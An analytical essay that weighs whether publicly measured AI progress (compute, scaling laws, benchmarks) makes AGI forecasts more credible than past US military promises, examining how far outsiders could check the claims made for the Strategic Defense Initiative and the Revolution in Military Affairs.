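# Measured AI progress compared with unverifiable claims of military transformation

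## The argument that AI progress is measured and earlier promises were not

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ, but the term roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Some researchers and former officials expect it within a few years and treat its arrival as a matter of national security. Some people who study defense are wary of that forecast because they have heard similar ones. Since 1945, officials, contractors and scholars have repeatedly told the US armed forces that a new technology was about to transform war, and quite often the technology came late, did less than promised, or never came. One answer to the skeptics is that outsiders can watch AI improve, because researchers publish figures for the computing power that goes into AI systems, their test scores, and the length of the tasks they can finish. The argument from measurement is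 that AI forecasts therefore deserve more trust than past defense promises.

One of the earlier promises most relevant to the comparison is the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which President Ronald Reagan announced in 1983 to defend the United States against Soviet ballistic missiles. The system was meant to detect launches and track warheads with satellites and other sensors, then destroy the warheads before they landed, using non-nuclear interceptors and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. Critics called it Star Wars. General James Abrahamson, who ran the program, said that "we can do just about anything, technically, if we just decide to do it." Lin (2026) quotes him in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* and adds that the program cost tens of billions of dollars and never led to the deployment of a defensive weapon.

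The Revolution in Military Affairs (RMA) was a thesis, prominent in the 1990s, that sensors, networks and precision weapons were changing the nature of war. In the 1991 Gulf War, precision-guided weapons disabled Iraqi command and control, and according to *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2025), strategists took the coalition's victory as proof of the thesis. Some of them expected the new systems to "lift the fog of war," the uncertainty that commanders have always faced. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has published a defense of the RMA as a framework for judging how technologies, including AI, affect warfare. It treats the expectation that the fog would lift as a misreading of the RMA.

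### The skeptic's inference

The skeptic estimates a new case's chance of success from a reference class, a set of past cases. If most of those cases disappointed, the new one starts with poor odds, and its supporters have to show why it is an exception.

The New Republic's *A.I. Won’t Transform War. It’ll Only Make Venture Capitalists Richer* covers the nuclear weapons of the 1950s, the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam, Reagan's missile shield and the networked warfare of the RMA. It concludes that such weapons either fell short of the advertising or did not suit the wars the country fought. In *The Case for Caution*, Plummer (2025) describes what he calls a graveyard of American defense revolutions. His main example is the Pentomic Army of the 1950s, in which the Army replaced its regiments with battle groups designed for a nuclear battlefield, then found them too small to keep up a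 long fight. He also includes the RMA and Future Combat Systems, the Army's canceled plan for networked and unmanned formations.

AI was also the subject of an earlier military promise that went unmet. In 1983, the year Reagan announced his missile defense program, the US military's research arm began a ten-year, $1 billion program in machine intelligence. *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) reports that the Pentagon considered the program a failure and that funders then avoided the field for years, a period known as an AI winter. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) compares technologists to Tantalus, who in Greek myth reaches forever for fruit he cannot grasp, because the promise of military AI keeps receding.

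The New Republic's writers and Plummer are discussing AI in weapons and military staffs, not AGI. Plummer even grants that AI has revolutionary potential, and objects only to reorganizing the armed forces around it now. It is natural to use their history to discount AGI forecasts, but doing so goes beyond their argument and is partly a reconstruction of what skeptics mean.

The other qualification is that the class contains successes, and Lin gives GPS as an example. In 1977 Congress's auditors criticized the program because the military's own users had not formally established a need for it, and at the start of the 1991 Gulf War a portable receiver still weighed eight kilograms. Today nearly every American vehicle and weapon that moves relies on GPS. Lin treats this as an example of Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate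 it in the long run. On that reading, the history gives much more reason to doubt predictions about dates and early effects than predictions about eventual importance. It still supports skepticism about "AGI within a few years", which is a claim about a date.

### The people who reply

Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said in a March 2025 interview that the trend lines he had seen there were very clear. He gave a fuller account late that year in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, noted that people are always announcing the next big thing and asked whether this group had picked the right one by luck. Buchanan replied that his conviction dated from 2018 to 2020, when researchers worked out the scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. He said the 2020 paper by Dario Amodei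 and colleagues "put real math behind the intuition" that computing power mattered most. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in May 2020, gave him further evidence that large investments produced more capable machines. By late 2025, he said, the scaling laws had held for five years.

Buchanan also conceded that when his group arrived at the White House in 2021, they could not prove their view to anyone, and he calls it validated only in hindsight. The main policy that came of it, the 2022 limits on selling advanced chips to China, did not depend on AGI. The government justified those limits by citing the chips' use in nuclear weapons work and codebreaking. Buchanan's record is therefore good evidence that a few people correctly recognized the importance of computing power from early numbers, but weaker evidence about AGI.

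Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the bolder claim. In 2024, in Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he argued that by 2027 AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and that accepting this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph." His unit is the order of magnitude, a factor of ten. He projects three things:

- Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. He relies on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which put GPT-2 (2019) at about 4 × 10²¹ operations and GPT-4 (2023) at between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. Over the longer run the growth is about half an order of magnitude a year.
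- Algorithmic efficiency, the saving in compute that better methods allow for the same performance. He puts this at another half an order of magnitude a year.
- "Unhobbling," his word for changes that release abilities a model already has, such as letting it reason step by step or giving it tools.

The first two combine into what he calls effective compute, which he expects to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4. But the two trends he states, each half an order of magnitude a year, would produce only 10,000-fold growth in that time. Reaching 100,000-fold requires the upper end of one of his ranges, such as a thousandfold increase in raw compute. He calls that increase plausible and a hundredfold increase very likely. He also describes a serious obstacle, which is that developers were running out of internet text to train on and progress would level off without some new method.

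Aschenbrenner moves from compute to ability by comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, and he expects another jump of the same size. Unlike the compute figures, which are estimates of something countable, the school ages are his judgment, and he admits that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed." Much depends on whether he is right about 2027. A reply in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, points out that if AGI is a decade away, governments don't need desperate measures to win a race by 2027 and gain ten years for work on safety.

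### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument from measurement runs as follows.

1. Outsiders could not check the claims for SDI and the RMA against public numbers.
2. Outsiders can check AI progress against public numbers.
3. The trends in those numbers have been regular enough for people to predict later results from earlier ones.
4. The quantities that people measure bear on the ability at issue, which here is AGI.

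Therefore the disappointments of SDI and the RMA are weak evidence about AI.

It is hard to find anyone who makes this whole argument in print, comparing SDI or the RMA with AI's measured progress. Premises 2 and 3 do have clear proponents. Aschenbrenner builds his case on published estimates and holds that models "predictably, reliably get better" with each tenfold increase in effective compute, and Buchanan says much the same about the scaling laws. Aschenbrenner also asserts premise 4. Buchanan accepts it for AI's importance to national security, but with a reservation about military use, discussed below.

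Premise 1 is a reconstruction, and so is the conclusion, at least as a reply to the history of defense. Aschenbrenner answers skeptics with a different reference class, made up of people who said that deep learning (the method behind current AI) would never manage some task and were soon proved wrong. His favorite example is MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, on which the best models went from about 5% to 50% in a year, far above what professional forecasters had expected. Much of his disagreement with the defense skeptics is over which class AGI belongs in, and the measurements don't settle that. The same forecast can belong both to a line of oversold claims about military technology and to a line of AI predictions that skeptics wrongly dismissed.

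The way officials used to argue gives some support to premise 1. In 1961 the Army's research director, Richard Morse, told Congress that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of Nike Zeus, a nuclear-armed missile defense. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said of SDI that the goal was so desirable that "we can and will find solutions" to whatever problems arose. Lin quotes both. A listener in 1961 or 1983 could weigh the speaker's authority but had no measured trend to extrapolate. Whether better numbers existed behind these assurances is a separate question, with different answers for SDI and the RMA.

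Some reasons for treating AI as an exception have nothing to do with measurement. Lin reports that defense startups call AI an "architectural" technology, meaning that it organizes existing equipment, as the assembly line did, and that developers can change it by updating software without retooling a factory. Physics also limits a program much less than it limits a laser. Lin cautions that certification, secrecy rules and operational testing may slow such software down in practice. Buchanan offers another reason, which is that AI is probably the first revolutionary technology since the railroad to come almost entirely from private companies. That removes one cause of past overselling, program managers who must talk up projects to protect their budgets, but it replaces them with companies that need to raise capital, which may be no better.

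### Four levels of measurement

Whether AI is "measured" depends on which of four levels of evidence one means: what people spend (input), how a part performs (component), how the whole performs in a test (system), or what happens in real use (field). For a football club, wages and training hours are inputs, sprint times measure components, and a practice match tests how the players combine as a system. A club can do well on all three and still be relegated, because its league position depends on matches against opponents who are trying to win.

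The AI measures fall at different points on this scale. Training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), is an input. Loss, the prediction error that training reduces, is a component measure. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to compute, data and model size, so it connects inputs to a component measure only. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A benchmark of separate exam questions measures a component, while one that requires a model to complete a whole job with tools is closer to a system test. Task horizon is a system measure of the longest task, in terms of the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%.

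The Navy's electromagnetic rail gun, a cannon that launches projectiles with magnetic fields instead of explosives, shows how results can differ between levels. The table's figures for it are from Lin.

| Level | Football club | Rail gun | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Wages, training hours | About $500 million over fifteen years | Money, data, training compute |
| Component | Sprint times, passing drills | Hypersonic projectile speeds and long ranges in tests | Loss; scores on separate questions |
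| System | Practice match | Rapid barrel wear, slow rate of fire, too little electrical power on ships | Benchmarks with tools and whole jobs; task horizons |
| Field | League results | None: the Navy canceled the program in 2021 | Results for users; in war, results against an enemy |

The rail gun's sponsors had good test results, but the weapon still failed when engineers had to make it fire repeatedly from a ship. Encouraging results alone therefore cannot distinguish AI from the earlier disappointments. Lin argues that nobody starts a program without some positive evidence, so early evidence always exists and usually looks good. A more modest and more defensible version of premise 2 is that AI might be different because its measures reach the system level, cover many models from competing developers, and go back years.

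Even the argument's supporters hesitate to infer results in the field from measured progress. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the country that invents AI may fail to use it, as with the tank, which the British and French invented in the First World War and the Germans used decisively at the start of the Second. He thinks the United States could win the race to build the best models and still fall behind militarily. For civilian use, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* similarly separates the invention of a method from its development into products, firms' decisions to use them, and their slow spread through society, which is slowest where safety is at stake.

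There are fewer tools for measuring AI progress in military work. According to *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, most benchmarks test models under controlled conditions, with clean data and unambiguous tasks, and most defense benchmarks concern text-based cyberattacks or biosecurity. The Defense Department has published guidelines for testing AI but keeps no active collection of benchmarks based on military work. Premise 4 is therefore weakest for the claim made for SDI and the RMA, that they would transform war.

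Premise 4 has a different problem when applied to AGI. Tech Policy Press' *What Happens When Superintelligence Doesn’t Appear in a Few Months* argues that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, is harder to measure than fusion power or quantum computing because nobody has made clear what would count as reaching it. Fusion has a clear test, which is whether a reactor yields more energy than it takes in. When the goal is vague, knowing how fast AI is improving isn't enough to predict when it will get there. The objection is weaker against Aschenbrenner's own target, AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, since one could at least list the tasks in that job and check them off.

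### Lindsay's objection

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech who writes on military information technology, argues that the data on AI progress are "highly interpreted and contested," and that extrapolations from them look scientific but rest on dubious assumptions. His example is "AI 2027," a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, that extends an exponential trend to superintelligence. He writes that the result is an "illusion of precision" that serves people who gain from the belief that AGI is near: companies raising money for datacenters, contractors selling AI weapons, and officials who want a race with China.

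He is right that the data need interpreting, even at the bottom of the scale. The compute figure for GPT-4 is an outside group's estimate with a fivefold range. Situational Awareness concedes that the leading laboratories no longer publish their efficiency gains, so half of the "effective compute" trend is inferred from prices and older papers. But a fivefold uncertainty makes little difference to a trend that covers growth of several thousandfold. Interpretation is a bigger problem higher up the scale, where someone has to decide what a benchmark score or a school age stands for.

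The point about motives is also fair, but it weakens the argument less than it seems to. A company's wish to look impressive is a good reason for others to check its figures, which premise 2 claims they can do, but it does not make the figures wrong. Lindsay's short essay does not examine any single measure in detail, so it leaves open which measures would hold up if checked.

Lindsay puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. His objection to the data doesn't support that estimate, because poor measurements and falsely precise extrapolations would justify a wider spread of possible dates, including some early ones. The estimate rests on his view of what intelligence is. Following the philosopher John Haugeland, he holds that computers do not "give a damn": they have no stake in anything, cannot make moral or institutional commitments, and so cannot supply the judgment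 on which command in war depends. He grants that machines will beat people at many particular tasks, as they already do at chess and Go, but denies that these victories add up to general intelligence, so a benchmark record full of them would not change his mind. His disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore mainly over premise 4.

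## What could and could not be checked in the Strategic Defense Initiative

Contrary to premise 1, outsiders had public numbers against which to check the claims for SDI's most famous components, the lasers and particle beams. Physicists disagreed sharply after Reagan's 1983 speech about whether such weapons could work, so their professional body, the American Physical Society (APS), asked sixteen scientists to study the question. The group came from universities, industry, the weapons laboratories and the armed forces. Its members heard presentations from people inside the program and published an unclassified report in April 1987.

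### Lasers and particle beams

The best time to destroy a missile is the boost phase, the few minutes when its engines are burning and all its warheads are still aboard. *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, by Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, compared the best results achieved by then with the performance needed to defend the whole country. The table gives their figures, with a later correction for the chemical laser.

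| Weapon | Best result by 1987 | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical laser (hydrogen or deuterium fluoride) | Over 1 megawatt | About 20-fold |
| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000-fold |
| Excimer laser (pulses of ultraviolet light) | About 10 kilojoules in one pulse | At least 10,000-fold |
| Free-electron laser (light from electrons in a magnetic field) | About 1 megawatt at its peak | 100,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold |
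| Neutral particle beam | Enough energy per particle, at a hundredth of the current | About 100-fold |
| Electron beam | Guided over 95 meters | At least 1,000-fold in average power |
| X-ray laser | A working device, powered by a nuclear explosion | Unknown |

The physicists gave no ratio for the free-electron laser because several ideas behind a more powerful version still needed experimental proof. The ratio here comes from dividing their figures.

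The supporting equipment had similar gaps. A ground-based laser has to correct its beam for turbulence in the air, using a mirror that many small motors bend into shape. Experimenters had managed this at low power with fewer than 100 motors, but a weapon would need more than 10,000.

Bloembergen and colleagues wrote that nobody had enough information to decide whether the weapons were possible, and that getting it would take a decade or more of intensive research even if all went well.

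Supporters of SDI attacked the report, and some of their criticism was correct. In *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987), Gregory Canavan, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, pointed out that the summary put the required increase in chemical laser power at a factor of 100, although the body of the report mentioned a laser of more than a megawatt. Bloembergen and Patel admitted the mistake and corrected the factor to 20. They blamed the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office that ran the program, for changing its classification rules during a seven-month review of their text. SDIO answered that it had commented only on classification and that the editing was the society's job.

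Estimates of the energy an excimer laser would need differed sixteenfold because the width of its spot on the missile had not been measured. Both sides accepted that a pulse had to deliver about 5 kilojoules per square centimeter. Canavan assumed a spot 10 centimeters in radius, which required 1.6 megajoules at the target and, allowing for a fourfold loss on the way, about 6 at the laser. Bloembergen and Patel replied that 10 centimeters was only the smallest spot that made a laboratory test valid. They argued that a beam sent up through the atmosphere and reflected off mirrors in space would spread to between 30 centimeters and a meter, and would therefore need at least 25 megajoules at the target and 100 at the laser.

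Bloembergen and Patel said there was no dispute about the basic physics or the equations. In its official response, SDIO accepted their description of existing technology but called many of the conclusions "unduly pessimistic." Both sides agreed fairly closely on what the weapons could already do and argued mainly about what a defense would require. The requirements depended on how many lasers would share the work, how high they would orbit, and what the Soviet Union would do to its missiles.

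The numbers also gave the distance to a goal at only one moment. There was no regular series, like those AI forecasters have, from which anyone could work out how fast the gap was closing. There was some public evidence about pace, and it was discouraging. *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs for Congress, found that the schedule for SDI's planned space laser had slipped by up to two years and that SDIO had built a laser that had not yet produced a beam. AI forecasters are in roughly the opposite position, with good data on pace but no agreed distance to AGI.

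By the time the physicists published, SDIO had shifted to a plan to deploy interceptors that would destroy missiles by hitting them, and to use lasers and particle beams mostly to spot decoys. The APS group had not studied interceptors as weapons in their own right, but the program's own laboratories had. A press clipping in the files of the Reagan Library (2025) describes a report in which the Livermore weapons laboratory concluded that the system planned for the mid-1990s would not be an effective shield against a Soviet attack, and that the United States would need many more weapons in space than planned.

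### Nitze's threshold

Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, set two conditions for deployment in a speech in February 1985. The defense had to be survivable, since an easily destroyed system would invite an attack at the start of a war. Adding to it also had to cost less than overcoming it. If a new Soviet warhead cost less than the extra defense needed to stop it, the Soviet Union could keep buying warheads until the defense failed. Supporters and critics could both judge SDI by these conditions, and it could clearly fail them.

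The APS physicists called the system's survivability "highly questionable at present." Satellites follow known orbits, so an enemy can aim at them for far longer than a defender can aim at a rising missile. Their mirrors and sensors are also more fragile than a warhead. The United States would have to assemble the system piece by piece and would have the least protection while doing so. A Soviet laser too weak to destroy missiles might still blind the satellites, so the Soviet Union did not need to match American technology.

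Physicists could estimate parts of the cost comparison. The Soviet Union could cheaply coat its missiles with heat-absorbing material, but the added weight would reduce the number of warheads they could carry. Bloembergen and Patel calculated that a missile with one gram of coating per square centimeter could still carry 60 to 70 percent of its warheads. Canavan assumed twice as much coating and got 30 to 50 percent. The Soviet Union could also use decoys. Bloembergen and colleagues estimated that its existing missiles could release half a million or more warheads and decoys, and that an 80 percent effective boost-phase defense would still leave 100,000 objects for later layers to sort.

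Nobody could turn this into a reliable cost ratio. The APS group made no cost estimate because too little was known about the hardware. SDIO estimated the cost of the first phase of deployment, and in October 1988 cut its estimate from $145.7 billion to $69.1 billion. GAO reported that the cut came partly from planning to buy fewer weapons and sensors, including 51 percent fewer space-based interceptors. GAO's later *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1990) found that overly optimistic assumptions had lowered the new figure by at least $5 billion, which is small compared with the $77 billion cut. Nitze's cost condition was clear, but outsiders could apply it only roughly. Even a good American estimate would have covered only half of the comparison, and the other half depended on what the Soviet Union chose to build and what it paid.

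### Software and the whole system

The hardest component to check was the software for battle management. It would have to combine data from the sensors, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons and confirm hits within the half hour or so a missile takes to arrive. David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned in 1985 from the panel that advised SDIO on this problem and explained his reasons in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

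Parnas argued that every large program contains errors its designers miss, and that engineers come to trust such a program after people have used it, found most of the errors and repaired them. Testing reveals less about a program than about a bridge, which behaves much the same under loads of 40 and 41 tons, because a program can handle one input correctly and fail on the next. The first real use of SDI's software would be in a nuclear war. It would face missiles and decoys that its programmers could only guess at, while the enemy attacked its computers and sensors, and nobody would have time to fix it. No rehearsal could reproduce those conditions. Parnas concluded that the United States could never have good reason to trust the software, even if it happened to work, and so would never dare to rely on it in place of nuclear deterrence.

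Other advisers to SDIO, known as the Eastport group, replied in December 1985 that the software was feasible if SDIO chose a different design. They agreed that the contractors' early plans, which linked all the parts tightly, were a mistake. They wanted many loosely connected units, each able to fight with little help from the others, so that engineers could test one unit and infer how the whole system would perform. This is a good answer to part of Parnas's argument because it limits how far a single breakdown can spread. It helps less against an enemy who finds a way to fool the software, because units running the same software could all fail together.

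Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged in its 1988 report *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* that the system had a significant chance of failing catastrophically the first time it had to fight, which would presumably also be the only time. That is close to Parnas's position, though it is a judgment about software engineering in general. SDI's software did not exist, so nobody had measured its failure rate.

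SDIO planned to fill the gap with simulation. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), an audit of the National Test Bed, described computers for assessing a defense without building or deploying it. SDIO also relied on simulation to estimate the value of Brilliant Pebbles, a proposed layer of small interceptors in orbit, and the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO to identify the critical assumptions behind the estimate. Simulations can expose many mistakes, but they include only the attacks their designers have thought of.

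Small tests could not replace a full one either. Bloembergen and colleagues warned that a defense with too many objects to track would collapse suddenly instead of letting a few more warheads through. Intercepting one target, or even ten, would therefore be little evidence of how the defense would perform against 100,000 objects.

Some checks that were possible never took place. In 1989 the Army Science Board noted that the Pentagon had set no criteria for how well a system had to distinguish warheads from decoys before development moved to the next stage. Contractors had scheduled software demonstrations and systems integration tests for Brilliant Pebbles in 1994 and 1995, but Defense Department auditors learned that the tests would not happen because the Pentagon was ending the program. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (February 1992), a report on the program's computing and communications,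 described repeated changes of objectives and design over nearly a decade, so there was never a settled system to test.

### What officials reported

Each interceptor flight produced a measurement, but the public depended on SDIO and the Army to report the results. GAO's later audits give some idea of how far the public could rely on those reports.

The best-known flight was the fourth test of the Homing Overlay Experiment, in June 1984. The Army launched a target from California and an interceptor from Kwajalein in the Pacific. The interceptor was meant to find the target by its heat and collide with it. It hit, and the SMDC/ARSTRAT Historical Office's *The first ‘hit-to-kill’ kinetic energy interceptor missile* calls this the first such success in the history of missile defense. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* reports that former Reagan officials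 told the New York Times in 1993 that the Pentagon had rigged the test.

GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that the hit was real, as officials had claimed, and that the interceptor's own sensor had guided it. But for the first two tests, the Army had a plan to make near misses look like hits in order to mislead the Soviet Union. It dropped the plan before the third test, and the Pentagon never told Congress about it. The Pentagon also did not disclose that engineers had made the target easier for the sensor to see, a step GAO thought reasonable because of doubts about the sensor. Outsiders did not learn how easy the target had been until ten years later.

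Reports on later interceptors were less accurate. SDIO flew seven early versions between January 1990 and March 1992 and claimed five successes. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992), published that September, found that officials had inaccurately described some results of four of the seven tests:

- In the first test of a heat-seeking interceptor for use inside the atmosphere, the Army claimed that a protective cover over the sensor's window had proved effective, which was wrong. Its claim that the window's cooling worked was accurate.
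- In the first test of a ground-based interceptor for use above the atmosphere, the Army had met its goals but wrongly claimed that the interceptor had told the target apart from other objects.
- A test of a very small interceptor succeeded in its main goals, but the Army gave inaccurate information about altitude and the target's position.
- SDIO called a Brilliant Pebbles flight 90 percent successful after reducing its objectives. It never tested the tracking software meant for intercepting targets, or tried the harder daytime tests.

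GAO also found that officials had reported the failures honestly, including an explosion at ignition. SDI officials disputed most of the allegations (Aviation Week, 1992). GAO's findings show a pattern of officials exaggerating partial successes, which is harder for an outsider to notice than a false report of a hit.

Secrecy mattered most for the X-ray laser, which would use a nuclear explosion to power its beam. Edward Teller, the founder of the Livermore laboratory, wrote to the White House in 1983 and 1984 about its great promise. Roy Woodruff, who directed the research, accused Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood of giving officials falsely optimistic information. The Los Angeles Times article *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data* reports Woodruff's statement that he lost his senior post and ended up in an entry-level job after making the charge. Some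 people with access to the facts were also skeptical. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reports that Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's top weapons technology official, said shortly after Reagan's speech that there had been no breakthroughs.

GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), its report on the X-ray laser, found that Woodruff and other Livermore managers had made statements similar to most of those he complained about. Woodruff had also drafted letters to correct the record but did not send them because the laboratory's director asked him not to. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989), a congressman called the report misleading and biased and demanded a retraction, which GAO refused. But evidence that several people at Livermore were optimistic does little to show whether the laser would have worked.

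Outsiders had almost no way to check whether the laser driven by a nuclear explosion worked. The APS physicists left out the explosion because it was "an inherently classified subject," and reported only that nobody had proved the laser could become a useful weapon. In 1986 GAO told members of Congress that Livermore scientists had questioned the accuracy of some experimental data, but gave the details in a classified briefing. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* that Energy Secretary John Herrington then warned weapons scientists against airing their disagreements in public.

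### How far premise 1 holds

By 1987 anyone could check the assurances that Abrahamson and Weinberger gave about SDI against published gaps of between 20-fold and 100,000-fold. Lin presents Abrahamson's assurances as an example of the armed forces' "can-do" ethos, the habit of pressing on with a mission despite obstacles. The physicists' caution has held up well, since Lin reports in 2026 that the United States has still not fully deployed a directed-energy weapon.

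Premise 1, then, is mostly false for components. The power of most lasers and the energy of particle beams were public, with enough detail for opponents to correct each other's arithmetic. The premise is true of the X-ray laser and partly true of the interceptor flights, where classification or selective reporting kept outsiders from the evidence for years. It is also true of the whole system, though secrecy was a smaller obstacle there. Even if every document had been released, no one could have known without a war how the software would cope with thousands of real missiles, or how much the Soviet Union would spend to defeat the system.

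SDI is therefore a poor example of a promise that could not be measured. The public figures were sufficient to justify skepticism, and the program's leaders kept making confident claims anyway. This gives some support to the argument from measurement, because the component figures were grounds to expect trouble, and trouble followed. But those figures were useful because physicists could compare them with a stated requirement. Favorable component figures would not have shown that the shield worked, since the software, the decoys and the Soviet response would all have remained untested.

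## What could and could not be checked in the Revolution in Military Affairs

Physicists could work out roughly what SDI had to achieve because it was a single program with a stated purpose. The RMA was a thesis about warfare in general, so anyone testing it first has to settle what its proponents predicted.

Soviet military writers had the idea first. In the 1980s they concluded that American sensors and precision weapons would defeat their plan for a war in Europe, which relied on attacking with larger numbers of troops in successive waves. Andrew Marshall, the director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, turned their analysis into a general account of how warfare changes. In a memorandum quoted in *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"* (Daniels, 2022), Marshall wrote that technology makes a revolution possible, but the revolution happens only when armed forces develop new ways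 of operating and, often, new organizations.

In the early 1990s Marshall's office judged that such a period was probably beginning. Andrew Krepinevich, who had worked for Marshall, recalls in *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the Pentagon's leaders soon agreed. By 1996 Admiral William Owens was promoting a "system of systems," a network of sensors and weapons that could find, track and destroy targets on one battlefield or anywhere in the world. In the late 1990s John Garstka and others developed a doctrine called network-centric warfare. They expressed it as a chain of causes in which networks help forces share information, shared information gives everyone a better picture of the battle, a better picture lets units coordinate without waiting for orders, and all this greatly increases their effectiveness.

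Some of the predictions included numbers or could easily have been given them. A few proponents expected light vehicles to travel at up to 200 kilometers an hour and survive through speed and good information instead of heavy armor. Contractors and officials claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. Network-centric warfare implied that connected forces would beat the same enemy more often than identical forces without the network. Other predictions about war's character, such as that commanders would see through the fog of war or that the new methods would make existing ones obsolete, came with no threshold for judging whether they had come true.

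Proponents of the RMA also based their claims partly on a publicly measured trend. O'Hanlon (2018), in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, recalls that they often cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They tended to argue that other fields, including rocketry and ground vehicles, were beginning to advance at a similar pace. The trend in chips was real and it continued, from roughly 10 million transistors in 2000 to more than 1 billion in 2015. The weak point in the argument was the step from this trend, which anyone could check, to progress in other fields.

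### Guided weapons

The most visible change was the growing use of guided weapons. They made up 9 percent of the munitions used in the 1991 Gulf War, according to Air Force Magazine (2000), and 68 percent (19,948 of 29,199) in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Air Force figures reported by Air Force Magazine (2003).

The share of guided weapons rose mainly because air forces dropped far fewer unguided ones, so the increase is slightly misleading. They used about the same number of guided weapons in both wars. A briefing published by NDIA, a defense industry association, lists 17,162 in the 43 days of the 1991 war and 17,799 in 30 days of the 2003 war. (The second figure is about 2,000 lower than the Air Force's, so the two counts must follow different rules.) If 17,162 was 9 percent of the total in 1991, the total was about 190,000, more than six times the total in 2003.

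This still counts in the thesis's favor, since the United States overthrew a government in 2003 with a small fraction of the munitions it had used to expel an army from Kuwait. Lower prices also changed what was possible. The same briefing estimates that delivering 250 guided weapons a day for thirty days would cost $14.7 billion with Tomahawk cruise missiles, at almost $2 million each, and $180 million with ordinary bombs fitted with satellite-guidance kits, at about $24,000 each.

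The share of guided weapons only describes what aircraft dropped. Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003) notes that the Air Force's report on the 2003 campaign did not assess the accuracy of any of the bombs. For the 1991 Gulf War, congressional auditors at GAO found that the F-117 stealth aircraft had hit its targets with 41 to 60 percent of its bombs. GAO considered that highly effective, but the Pentagon and the manufacturer had reported 80 percent. The war also did not demonstrate the claim of one bomb for one target. On average, aircraft delivered 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target they successfully attacked.

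That average also casts some doubt on enthusiasts' often-repeated claim that laser-guided bombs made up 4.3 percent of the munitions in 1991 and did 75 percent of the damage. If a typical target received both kinds, someone had to decide which kind to credit with the damage.

### Air combat with and without a data link

The best evidence for network-centric warfare came from training flights. In the mid-1990s, at the request of Congress, the Air Force compared two groups of F-15 fighters. Both had ordinary voice radio, and one also had Link 16, a data link that shows the positions of friendly and enemy aircraft on a screen in each cockpit. RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon, analyzed the results in 2005.

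The design was good by the standards of military testing. Crews flew more than 12,000 sorties, by day and by night, in engagements that ranged from two fighters against two to eight against sixteen. A radar aircraft directed both groups, both faced an enemy of the same capability, and the main difference between them was the data link. The table shows how many enemy aircraft each group "destroyed" for every aircraft it lost.

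| Conditions | Voice radio only | Voice radio and Link 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 |

Link 16 multiplied the ratio by about 2.6 in both cases. The RAND analysts then tried to explain why. Over the radio, a controller could describe about three aircraft every ten seconds, and the pilot had to work out each position in his head. After ten seconds the information was almost useless because a jet had moved too far. Link 16 could carry up to 128 reports a second. The analysts scored each pilot's information, giving full marks to a position less than a second old, a quarter to one between one and ten seconds old, and nothing to anything older. Pilots with the link scored much higher.

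Pilots also said the link changed how they fought. A wingman, who would normally guard the lead aircraft, could attack as well, and fighters could chase an enemy toward others waiting with their radars off. This fits Marshall's view that new equipment brings benefits through new ways of operating.

There is much less evidence for the middle of the causal chain than for its two ends. The trials measured what equipment the pilots had and how many aircraft they shot down, but no one had recorded how pilots understood the battle or made decisions. To study this, RAND relied on formal interviews with two experienced pilots and discussions with four others. The Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, which promoted network-centric warfare, sponsored the project, and the official who monitored it, Garstka, had helped write the theory. This is a reason to treat the explanation with care, but it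 does not affect the kill ratios, which the Air Force had collected years earlier.

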